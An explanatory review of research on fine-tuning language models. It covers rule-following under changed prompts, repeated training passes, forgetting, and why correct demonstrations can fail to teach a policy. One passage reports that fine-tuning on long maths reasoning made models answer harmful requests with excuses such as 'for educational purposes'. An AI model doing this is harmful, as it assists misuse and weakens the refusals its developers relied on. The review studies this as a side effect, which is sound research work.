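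Training on varied prompts raised the models' score on renamed moves from zero to around 0.9, without any reasoning in the demonstrations. In the fake environment their score fell to zero, as expected if they were now using the instruction. On harder puzzles, the same models did no better overall than those trained on fixed prompts.

Reasoning helped most with the second box, which requires planning. It did not reliably help with renamed moves, especially when the new names were arbitrary mixes of symbols, digits and letters. Llama trained on reasoning with fixed prompts still scored 0.32 in the fake environment, so it often worked out the right move and then used the old name for it.

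The card game shows a different pattern:

| Training | Familiar hands | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0 | 0.06 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.01 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0 |
| Chain of thought | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
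| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.23 |
| RL | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.22 / 0.37 |

When the value of the face cards dropped to 5, a number the models had often calculated with, varied prompts again produced most of the improvement. But when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues tested, the two models scored only 0.07 and 0.06 with varied prompts alone. Lin and colleagues write that prompt diversity resolves the failures in that earlier study, but their own results on this test contradict that claim. Chain of thought raised the score to 0.86 for both models, even with fixed prompts.

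The column for numbers from 14 to 19 shows that models trained on answers alone solved only 2% of hands, even though the face-card rule hadn't changed. This suggests that unfamiliar numbers were enough to make them fail. The original card test introduced unfamiliar numbers along with a new rule, so we can't tell from its low scores how much of the failure came from using the old rule. The navigation task is better evidence for that because it mainly changed the names of the moves, much as the Sokoban test did. Varied prompts would probably have helped on navigation, though neither study tried them there.

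Reasoning probably helps with cards because the model can write down each value, try a combination and check the result. A model that goes straight to an equation has to find it in one go. In the games, a model that reasons can also take the rule from the prompt as it works. The policy agents trained by SFT alone had reasoning in their demonstrations too and still failed override, but they had learned to supply the rules from memory. Practice at reasoning from a remembered rule may do little to help a model read a new one.

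Wang and colleagues, who also trained models without the policy in the prompt, found mixed results on this point. On one of their image policies, the model trained by SFT on answers alone scored 15.2% on ordinary requests and 5.4% when the prompt changed the rules. With reasoning in the demonstrations, the scores were 17.8% and 16.4%. The untrained model scored 13.2% with the changed rules in its prompt, so training on answers alone had made it worse at applying them. Training with reasoning also worked better on the other image policy. On the tool policy, however, the model trained on answers alone lost less than four points when the rules changed, and it then scored nearly the same as the one trained with reasoning.

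Lin and colleagues also tried to fix this with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The strongest penalty on changes to the weights raised Llama's score on numbered moves from zero to 0.62, but lowered its score on familiar puzzles from 0.92 to 0.77. In the card game, the same penalty cut the familiar score from 0.71 to 0.15. A model held this close to its starting point keeps some of its ability to follow instructions but doesn't learn the task properly.

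### How well the reply to Chu and colleagues holds up

The zeros and the recoveries in these tables are hard to dispute, but comparisons between the better methods are much less certain. Lin and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and report the one with the best average across the tests, including the tests with new rules. This probably raises every method's scores a little. It can't have created the gap between zero and 0.9, since the models trained on answers alone were selected the same way and still scored zero. It could easily account for part of a lead such as 0.89 over 0.80.

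The reasoning examples used for chain-of-thought SFT came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had already trained with RL on the same games. They sampled 16 attempts at each puzzle and discarded the wrong ones. The success of chain-of-thought SFT therefore partly depended on RL. This weakens the claim that SFT makes RL unnecessary, unless good reasoning examples are available from another source, but it doesn't affect the claim that SFT can produce a model that copes with new rules.

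The Sokoban results are too weak to support much of a conclusion about RL, because the Llama model solved only 43% of *familiar* puzzles after RL, against 99% after SFT on reasoning. The reward was probably part of the problem. A move received the full reward only if it matched the expert's move, although a player can often reach the same square by going up then right or right then up. This made RL close to imitation, with less information per example. The card game is a fairer comparison because its reward depended on whether the equation was correct. RL did well there, and with Llama it beat every kind of SFT on five cards.

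Results in both studies also show that a fixed prompt alone isn't enough to make a model ignore the rules in it. The RL models of Chu and colleagues trained on unchanging prompts too, and their scores under the new rules went up. In the later study, scores also rose for models that learned the card game from reasoning with fixed prompts. The full collapse appeared when models imitated bare answers under such a prompt. Models trained with RL can also have trouble with prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports that three small models became more sensitive to the wording of the prompt after RL in text games. The role of the training method remains open, and a later comparison, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), finds that SFT can generalise as well as RL with matched amounts of data.

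The explanation does not cover every failure in the original study either. Chu and colleagues also trained a model on images of black cards and tested it on red ones, without changing the rules. SFT lowered the score from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%. They found that SFT had made the model worse at recognising cards, which rewording the rule would not have fixed. They suggest that SFT gave too little weight to the few tokens that name the cards because the rest of the answer contains so many more.

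Varied prompts taught the models that the names of moves or the values of face cards can change, and the tests changed those same things. This is the main limitation for anyone training an agent on a real policy. The total stayed at 24 in both the varied training and the tests, so if the explanation is right, a model might well ignore a new total. A baggage policy has allowances, fees, cabins and exceptions, and a developer who varied only the fee could end up with an agent that reads the fee and ignores the rest. These experiments don't show how many parts of a long document a developer must vary before a model learns to read all of it.

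### Unchanging instructions outside games

A model can also stop following an instruction that nobody has changed. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 40,000 meal descriptions to estimate the nutrients in each meal. Every prompt included instructions to explain the estimate in the language of the description and to point out any input unrelated to food. But all the training descriptions were in English and about meals, so neither instruction made a difference during training.

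After SFT, the models' average error on the estimates fell by more than half. When given a description in another language, they replied in that language only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. Their success at recognising input that wasn't food dropped from 98.8% to 22.6%. The researchers measured both by searching for stock phrases such as "contributes about", which is crude, but the drops are far too large for that to matter much.

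Ten passes through thousands of English replies may have made English a habit, whatever the model did with the instruction. In practice the result is the same. A clause about pets could appear in every prompt of an airline's training data, but if no demonstration involved a pet, the agent might ignore the clause the first time a customer brought one.

The original models still followed the instructions, so Tang and colleagues gave the original model the fine-tuned model's answer as a draft and had it write the final reply. The share of replies in the right language recovered to 73.7% and recognition of non-food input to 98.0%, while the estimates stayed nearly as good as the fine-tuned model's. This requires running two models for every request, but no further training.

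For agents, the fixed element is the format in which they call tools. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that, on simple single-step tasks, models trained by SFT handled unfamiliar tools and situations as long as the format stayed the same, but got sharply worse when the format changed as well. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes a fine-tuned classifier that kept answering its old question when the prompt contained a new one about similar texts. Later training on general instructions largely fixed this.

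A model that ignores its instructions can look reliable in a common kind of test that only rewords them. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction in each run, and then tested them on paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning cut the variation in scores between paraphrases by 54% to 71% for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but made no clear difference at 8 billion. Lower variation may mean that a model understands the task well enough to recognize it in different wordings, but a model that ignored the instruction entirely would show no variation at all. To tell the two apart, a developer has to change what the instruction means and check whether the answers change with it.

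## When does more training make the model worse?

More training seldom lowers a model's score on the task it is trained on. The main exceptions are training on facts the model did not already know and making dozens of passes over a small set of examples. More often, that score holds or rises while the model gets worse at something else, such as following instructions in general, handling reworded questions or, as with the policy agents, answering questions about the rules.

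Studies that seem to disagree about whether more training makes a model worse have often increased different things. A developer can add distinct examples, make more passes over the same ones, use more computation in total, or add data in a single format. These can overlap. For example, eight passes over 1,000 examples take as many training steps as one pass over 8,000.

### Distinct examples

The clearest drop in scores on a trained task occurs with factual questions. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models to answer questions about places from memory. They trained for one pass over each training set, and the sets ranged from 60 examples to many thousands. Scores rose up to 240 examples and then usually fell.

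How far they fell depended on what the model already knew. Before training, the researchers had the original model complete each fact many times, in up to 21 wordings, and sorted the facts by how often it was right. They then trained separate models on each group. These are the percentages of test questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly in one set of runs:

| How often the original model knew the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
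|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 |

The test questions were about facts that weren't in the training examples, so the test measures whether the model can still recall what it learned in pretraining. Training on familiar facts gives the model practice at this. When a fact is unfamiliar, the model has nothing to recall, and training can lower the loss only by changing the weights until the model produces the answer. Ye and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained on many unfamiliar facts moved furthest from those of the original model. On the questions the original model had known best, models scored 83% after training on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, compared with 93% after training on well-known ones.

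According to the paper's abstract, the drop was up to 14%. That figure appears to compare training on 240 half-known facts with training on 1,920 unknown ones, so the two sets differ in both size and the kind of facts they contain. When both sets contained unknown facts, the average drop was 8.9 points. The researchers could also undo the drop by restoring the original values of the 40% of weights that had changed most. This raised the score from 45.0 to 55.4, so the model did not need the harmful changes to answer questions.

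The rules of an artificial policy are just as unfamiliar to a model, yet the policy agents improved with every increase in data. This is probably because they were tested on the same rules they were trained on, whereas learning where one town is doesn't help a model locate another. These results suggest that the risk for an airline agent is damage to its older knowledge, such as which airports serve a city.

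New examples help on ordinary business tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used data from customers of their company, Baseten. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, each used once, lowered the validation loss (the loss on reference responses kept out of training) by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. The gain was nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

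### Passes over the same examples

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions to maths problems and compared it after three and ten passes through the data. Accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems was similar, at 75.6% after three passes and 76.4% after ten. But perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on the reference solutions was more than four times as high after ten passes.

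They call this combination over-memorisation. It can happen because a maths problem has many valid solutions and the reference shows only one. A model that has come to put most of its probability on a different solution gives the reference a low probability but can still reach the right answer.

After the extra passes, average accuracy on six other sets of maths and science questions fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, though nearly half of the fall came from one set and the score on another rose. When the researchers added harmless openings to the prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," the three-pass model's score fell by 1.5 points on average and the ten-pass model's by 4.0. These differences are small and come from one pair of saved models, so they are weak evidence that the extra passes did harm.

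A much larger effect runs the other way. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave every model 51,200 training steps with one example per step, and varied only how many of those examples were distinct. The examples contained long chains of thought written by stronger models. The scores are averages over two years of a competition in mathematics and a set of graduate-level science questions:

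| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The researchers chose the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, to suit the single pass, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured new data. Each model stopped improving at about the point where it could predict nearly every token of its training examples. After that, the two Qwen models got worse, the smaller one badly. Rows further down the table also use fewer distinct examples, so the late decline may be due as much to having only 400 examples as to seeing them 128 times.

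Much of the benefit seems to have come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers before running out of space, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. The content of the reasoning mattered little. Olmo3-7B did about as well after training on chains of thought that ended in wrong answers, scoring 40.0% against 37.3% on one year's competition after 16 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had. The results fit that explanation, which is also a reason not to expect the same benefit when the examples have to teach an unfamiliar rule.

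Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, confirmed the advantage of repetition with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same batch size and number of steps, the model scored 61.7% on competition maths after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. Repetition also did better on IFEval, the instruction-following test, scoring 63.4% against 59.8%. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples, which took eight times the computation, beat both.

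O'Neill and colleagues advise developers to stop after about two passes through the training data and to spend any further training on fresh examples. On their four customer tasks, validation loss was lowest at around two passes and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. For the same number of training steps, using 10,000 distinct examples gave a lower loss than repeating 5,000 in all 12 comparisons.

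The score that customers care about, a language model's rating of the outputs against each customer's own criteria, did not follow the loss. It held or rose through eight passes. These scores may be too high, because the researchers had revised the training examples until they passed the same evaluation. IFEval fell in about half the cases. In the steepest case, a Qwen model trained on customer support started at about 0.78, then scored 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. A single further run suggests that repetition wasn't the only cause. After eight passes, IFEval was 0.15 when the learning rate was held constant, compared with 0.39 when it shrank as usual.

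### Damage that appears later

Repeating training examples can do harm that doesn't show up in a score taken at the end of training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, started with a Qwen model that already solved about 95% of a set of competition problems and trained two copies on the model's own correct solutions. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both still solved about 95% of the problems. Sheikh then trained each copy once on several thousand everyday instructions unrelated to maths. The copy trained without repetition stayed at 95% on the competition problems, and the other fell to 86%.

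A third copy saw the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time, and it lost no accuracy. The harm came from repeating the same texts, not from having too few problems. After a harsher version of the later training had lowered the drilled model's accuracy to 59%, five steps of training on new worked solutions restored almost all of it. In a gentler version, replacing 6.25% of each batch with original data prevented nearly all of the loss. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so full fine-tuning might behave differently.

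Sheikh also tested a skill the model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. Here repetition hurt performance immediately. The model that saw each solution once scored 66.3%, while the one that saw fewer solutions several times each scored 37.9%. Learning a new business rule is more like this task than like competition maths.

### Total computation

Stopping early can make SFT look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 maths problems with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, it was much better at maths but worse than the original model at following instructions and writing open-ended answers. After eight passes, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, had risen from the original 64.2% to 68.9%, and a coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Longer training doesn't always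 help. In the experiments with changed game rules, success collapsed as SFT continued, though those demonstrations gave only answers, without reasoning.

Ren and colleagues had to use aggressive training settings to make this model overfit. After sixteen passes with a shrinking learning rate, most scores were stable or still improving. When they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant for sixteen passes, all scores dropped, including those in maths.

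Bad examples made the model worse under the normal training schedule. The researchers kept the same maths problems but replaced the solutions with short human-written ones, some with missing steps. The coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and IFEval from 64.2% to 52.8%, with little or no recovery later in training. When the researchers used only the stronger model's final write-ups, without its exploratory reasoning, the coding score was 40.3% and IFEval reached 71.7%, higher than with the reasoning left in, so short solutions were not the problem in themselves.

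The model's strength also mattered. On the same data and schedule, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, while the larger ones recovered from the early dip. The small model kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it had copied the look of the reasoning. The source of the examples can also limit the gains from more training. When Kopiczko and colleagues used solutions from a weak teacher model, increasing training from 6,400 to 25,600 steps lowered the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 54.0% to 49.5%. With a stronger teacher, the same increase raised it from 55.0% to 66.6%.

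One side effect did not go away with longer training. All three of the main models that Ren and colleagues trained on long maths reasoning became more willing to answer harmful requests. After this training, 67.3% of the model's responses included an excuse for answering, such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. This matters for an agent whose policy requires it to refuse some requests, because the training data never mentioned refusals.

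### Data in one format

Training a model on more data in one format can improve its performance in that format only. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions in different formats. Adding 30% more multiple-choice data made it better at multiple choice but did not make its answers more consistent across formats. Adding the same amount of data in a mix of formats did improve consistency. Even a model trained on all four formats answered only 20% of questions correctly in every format, although it answered 92% correctly in at least one.

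More varied training data doesn't always help. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) compares models trained on forward reasoning problems, reversed versions of them, or both. The models trained on both were worse at telling good responses from irrelevant ones than models trained on either kind alone. The varied prompts in Lin and colleagues' games had a clearer purpose, because each one stated which rule applied.

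### Which conflicts can be explained

Researchers disagree about repeated passes over the training data partly because they use different measures. Ruan et al., Kopiczko et al. and O'Neill et al. all found that loss on held-out reference responses rose with repetition, while scores for correct or acceptable answers held steady or improved. O'Neill et al. prefer fresh examples mainly because of that loss. They compared fresh and repeated data on the actual tasks with only 50 test cases per model, too few to settle which is better.

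The length of the reasoning explains some of the rest, since a model has to learn to end a long answer, but it can't explain everything. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of arithmetic and tested them on longer chains. When the examples listed every operation but skipped some intermediate results, 64 passes over 6,000 examples beat a single pass over them. When the examples also left out some of the operations, the extra passes made the models worse. In both cases, 384,000 distinct examples seen once did better than 6,000 seen 64 times, at equal computation.

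Whether the model already has the skill explains more of the results. Repetition worked best in competition maths, where the model had gained most of its ability in pretraining. It worked worse than fresh data in Sheikh's base-7 multiplication and in the arithmetic chains. The last two are only two tasks, both artificial, and none of these studies compares repeated with fresh demonstrations of a policy document.

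The results on instruction-following still conflict. IFEval scores fell with more passes on customer tasks and rose with more passes on long maths reasoning. The models trained on customer tasks started with higher scores, which had further to fall, but one model that Ren and colleagues trained started at 51.1% and still dropped to 46.9%.

| Setting | Quantity increased | Trained task | Elsewhere |
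|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model did not know | Distinct examples, 240 to 1,920 | Falls | Falls less on other topics |
| Worked maths solutions | Passes, 3 to 10 | Level | Slightly worse on other tests and reworded prompts |
| Long reasoning, fixed number of steps | Passes, 1 to 8 | More than doubles | General knowledge falls less than with one pass over more data |
| Customer tasks | Passes, 2 to 8 | Holds or rises | Instruction-following falls in about half the cases |
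| Long maths reasoning, 14-billion-parameter model | Total computation, 1 to 8 passes | Rises | Most scores dip and recover, but refusals weaken |
| Question answering | Multiple-choice data only | Rises | No gain in consistency across formats |

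## Why can correct answers fail to teach the rule?

The main reason is that several rules usually fit the same correct answers, and nothing in SFT picks out the one the developer meant. The examples may also leave out some branches of the rule, and the training objective credits only one exact response, even when others are correct. Training can also move a model so far from its starting point that it loses abilities it needs to apply rules, such as following a new instruction.

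A single agent could suffer from all of these at once, but they call for different remedies:

| Explanation | In the baggage example | Remedy that should work if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination | "Two free bags" and "as many free bags as the prompt allows" give the same fees | Examples on which the rival rules disagree |
| Poor coverage | No training booking has a gold member in basic economy | Examples of the missing branch |
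| The objective | The agent gets no credit for working out the right fee another way | A change in how much each token counts |
| Drift | The agent computes fees but can no longer follow a new policy | Staying closer to the original model, or mixing in other data |

When a remedy fails, or helps only a little, that counts against the explanation behind it.

### Rules that fit the same answers

The main problem is usually called underdetermination. Two rules that give the same answers on every training example can have the same loss, however much their answers differ on other inputs. Which rule the model learns then depends on other things, such as its earlier training. This is how the same demonstrations could lead to different values in the cheese-preference experiment described below.

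In 2024, *Case-Based or Rule-Based* used simple addition to show the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the roughly 10,000 possible sums, it got all the others right. They then trained a new copy on everything except a block of 441 sums in which both numbers were close to 50. Although this copy had seen over 95% of all sums, it answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed in the middle.

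A model that had learned to add would have got the sums in the removed block right. A model that worked out each answer from similar sums would fail in the middle of the block, but it would still do well on the random test, where every new sum has close neighbours in the training data. High scores on the random test therefore could not show which kind of model GPT-2 was. The researchers found the same failures on four other tasks, including addition in base nine, and in larger models such as Llama-2-7B. But when they removed a smaller block, about ten numbers wide, GPT-2 got every sum right.

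They concluded that language models do arithmetic by cases rather than by rules. Later work shows that this does not hold for neural networks in general, since the small network in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* learned patterns missing from its training data.

Another study from 2024 had already shown that a model can memorise more and generalise better at the same time. Xie and colleagues estimate that their knights-and-knaves puzzles have around 10²⁴ versions with eight characters, far too many to cover with examples. A random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight roles right, and GPT-4o-mini solved almost none of these puzzles before training. After training on the answers to 10,000 of them, without reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new ones.

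Llama-3-8B's memorisation score rose during training, yet the model also became more likely to solve slightly changed versions of the puzzles it had solved. Both can happen because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. Suppose a model at first solves 40 out of 100 puzzles and fails 28 of those 40 after a small change, and later solves 90 and fails 45 of those 90 after a change. Its score rises from 0.28 to 0.45, while the share of solved puzzles that it fails after a change drops from 70% to 50%.

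The researchers also looked for signs of the rule inside the trained models. They fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activations to separate true statements about a puzzle from false ones, and in the middle layers it was almost always right. But they scored it on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to, which makes a high score easy to reach. The classifier's much lower score on the original model is more informative.

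A high memorisation score doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn a rule, but accuracy did fall almost to zero when knights became the liars. Xie and colleagues attribute this to an association between knights and honesty. Underdetermination could also explain this, because knights told the truth in every training puzzle and the model could therefore ignore the definition in the prompt, just as models ignored fixed instructions in the games that Lin and colleagues used.

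Underdetermination can't explain everything, because it shows only that a model *could* learn the wrong rule. The RL models of Chu and colleagues saw only one card rule in training, yet they improved under a new one. Underdetermination also can't explain why a model trained on varied prompts still gave wrong answers when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, since its training had ruled out the rival rule.

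### Branches that the examples rarely show

Real customers don't use every part of a policy equally often. Suppose that one branch of a rule applies to one case in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 random examples contain no such case is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 3,000 examples, the chance of missing the branch falls to 5%. But a long policy has many rare branches. If 20 of them are this rare, a random set of 1,000 examples will miss about seven on average, and a set of 3,000 will miss about one. Even the branches that are included may appear only once or twice.

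Nested conditions quickly create many branches, some of them rare. Three nested yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 branches for each value the agent must compute. If each condition holds in 10% of cases, independently of the others, all three hold in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or one in 1,000. An artificial policy like those of Liu and colleagues, with five tasks and five values to compute in each, could have up to 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 branches. If 1,000 demonstrations are spread evenly over the tasks, each task gets 200, and the chance that none of them covers a one-in-1,000 branch is 82%.

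In one version of the addition experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2 on worked column addition instead of bare answers. The model succeeded when the training data contained every step of a sum and failed otherwise. Much of the gap in the middle of the block of sums removed from the training data closed, but two triangles of failures remained. For example, the model could add 42 and 43, but not 47 and 48. The second sum requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column because of the carry, and every sum with that step was in the removed block. The first requires only 4 + 4, which the model had often seen in the units column.

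So for a model that reasons step by step, the examples have to cover each step but not every combination of steps. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* uses this to distinguish rules from cases. It calls the smallest pieces that a model has to memorise "unit rules", and says that a model reasons by rules if these are few enough for a training set of reasonable size to cover. For example, a model that adds column by column has to memorise only the sums of single digits, with and without a carry, while a model that memorises whole sums needs a separate piece for each one.

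A written rule can cover rare steps as well as common ones. In one study, researchers put a short program for addition in the prompt and trained models to quote the relevant line at each step. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Llama-2-7B, trained on far more examples, reached 91.1% on nine-digit numbers, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary worked steps. The remaining errors were slips such as removing one digit too many from a list. But the prompt contained the rule, so the result doesn't show that training had stored it in the models' weights.

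Poor coverage may be one reason policy agents learned more slowly as conditions became more deeply nested. It can't be the only reason, because untrained models with the whole policy in the prompt also did worse on deeper policies. It also doesn't explain why agents failed to answer questions about rules they had followed many times. A developer can check for poor coverage by adding a few dozen examples of one rare branch. If accuracy on that branch stays low, the problem is something other than coverage.

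### An objective that rewards one exact response

SFT and RL look quite different, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite SFT as a kind of RL with an odd reward. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a response y for some input, and let r(y) be its reward. RL tries to raise the average reward, which is the sum of p(y) r(y) over all possible responses. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises this sum fastest, its gradient, written ∇. Since ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), the RL gradient is

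Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

SFT lowers −log p(y\*), where y\* is the reference response, so it moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(y\*). To write this as a sum over all responses, let m(y) equal 1 if y is exactly the reference response and 0 otherwise:

∇log p(y\*) = Σ m(y) ∇log p(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y) changes nothing:

∇log p(y\*) = Σ p(y) [m(y) / p(y)] ∇log p(y)

This is the RL gradient with the reward r(y) = m(y) / p(y). SFT therefore acts like RL that rewards only the exact reference response, with a reward of 1 divided by the probability the model gave that response. A reference response with a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100.

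Wu and colleagues argue that these large rewards make training unstable and cause overfitting to unlikely responses. But the model would give a response with a reward of 100 only once in 100 attempts, so the high reward offsets the response's rarity and the update is not 100 times as large. The model converts each token's score into a probability p, and the gradient of the SFT loss for a single token with respect to that score has size 1 − p. That is 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.99 for one at 1%, so the gradient is about twice as large for the unlikely token.

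RL that also rewards only the exact reference doesn't divide by the probability, so its gradient has size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the token at 50% and 0.0099 for the one at 1%. SFT's gradient is twice as large for the first token and 100 times as large for the second.

To correct for this, Wu and colleagues multiply the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives it. They call the method dynamic fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen maths model on 100,000 worked problems and averaged its scores on five sets of maths problems:

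| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.92 |
| SFT | 18.01 |
| Correction applied to the whole response | 15.75 |
| Correction applied to each token | 31.58 |

The token-level correction also beat SFT on average for the four other models tested on maths. But the derivation is about whole responses, and the whole-response correction scored slightly below the untrained model. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so multiplying its loss by that number leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. The derivation therefore doesn't explain the token-level version's success, which may come mainly from making the model ignore tokens that don't fit what it already knows.

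Better data closed much of the gap without the correction. When the researchers trained the same model on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, ordinary SFT scored 29.16, although this run also made three passes through the data instead of one. Adding the correction raised the score to 38.19.

On factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while the corrected version lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that their method reinforces outputs the model already gives high probability, which doesn't help it learn something new. An arbitrary business rule is more like a new fact than like competition maths. If an airline charges $50 where most charge $30, the token "50" may start with a low probability, and the correction would give it little weight. None of these tests changed a rule after training, so they don't show whether the correction helps a model adapt.

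Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, attribute the failure to the length of responses instead. They divide a model's work on a problem into writing solutions and deciding whether to accept them or try again. A solution may take hundreds of tokens and the decision only a few, so the solution accounts for most of a loss summed over tokens, whereas an RL reward for the final answer applies equally to both. They cite earlier work in which models trained by SFT changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3% to 5% of the time, regardless of the share of corrections in the training data.

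An agent's choice between two branches of a policy could likewise make up only a small share of the loss on a long demonstration. But that share is larger than the token count suggests, because a choice to which the model assigns 50% probability adds as much to the loss as 69 tokens to which it assigns 99%. Also, Zhao and colleagues studied self-correction in arithmetic, which is a fairly different task from following a policy.

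The exact-match reward also gives no credit for other correct methods. An agent could work out a baggage fee by subtracting the free bags from the total, or by going through the bags one at a time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that SFT leaves a model with only the strategies used in its demonstrations, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. If the demonstrated strategy fails on new cases, the SFT model has no other strategy to use. In the paper's experiments, however, one model trained by SFT beat the RL models on a set of hard science questions outside the training data.

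Lin and colleagues got good results under new game rules with plain SFT by changing only the demonstrations and prompts. This is strong evidence that the objective itself is not the main obstacle, because if it were, plain SFT should fail whatever the data.

### Drift from the original model

Fine-tuning on one task can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the damage depends on how far training moves the model's responses on the new task from those of the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀ is the original model and p the trained one, it is

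KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

averaged over inputs. If the original gave "yes" and "no" 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. At 99% and 1% it is 1.61.

One study trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on the unrelated tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as the new skill improved. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

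A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a simple network to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Here the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%.

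Suppose the network sees a 4 and assigns a 40% probability to the label "4", 20% to "2" and the rest to odd digits. RL rewards both even labels and tends to preserve their two-to-one ratio, ending near 67% and 33%. SFT follows whatever labels the developer supplies. If those are always "8", the network's probabilities have to shift much further to reach the same accuracy. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels that kept this shift as small as possible, SFT forgot less than RL.

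The choice of training responses matters more than the name of the method. Training a language model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. The source of the demonstrations matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that training on demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in one of Google's Gemma models than in a smaller Qwen model.

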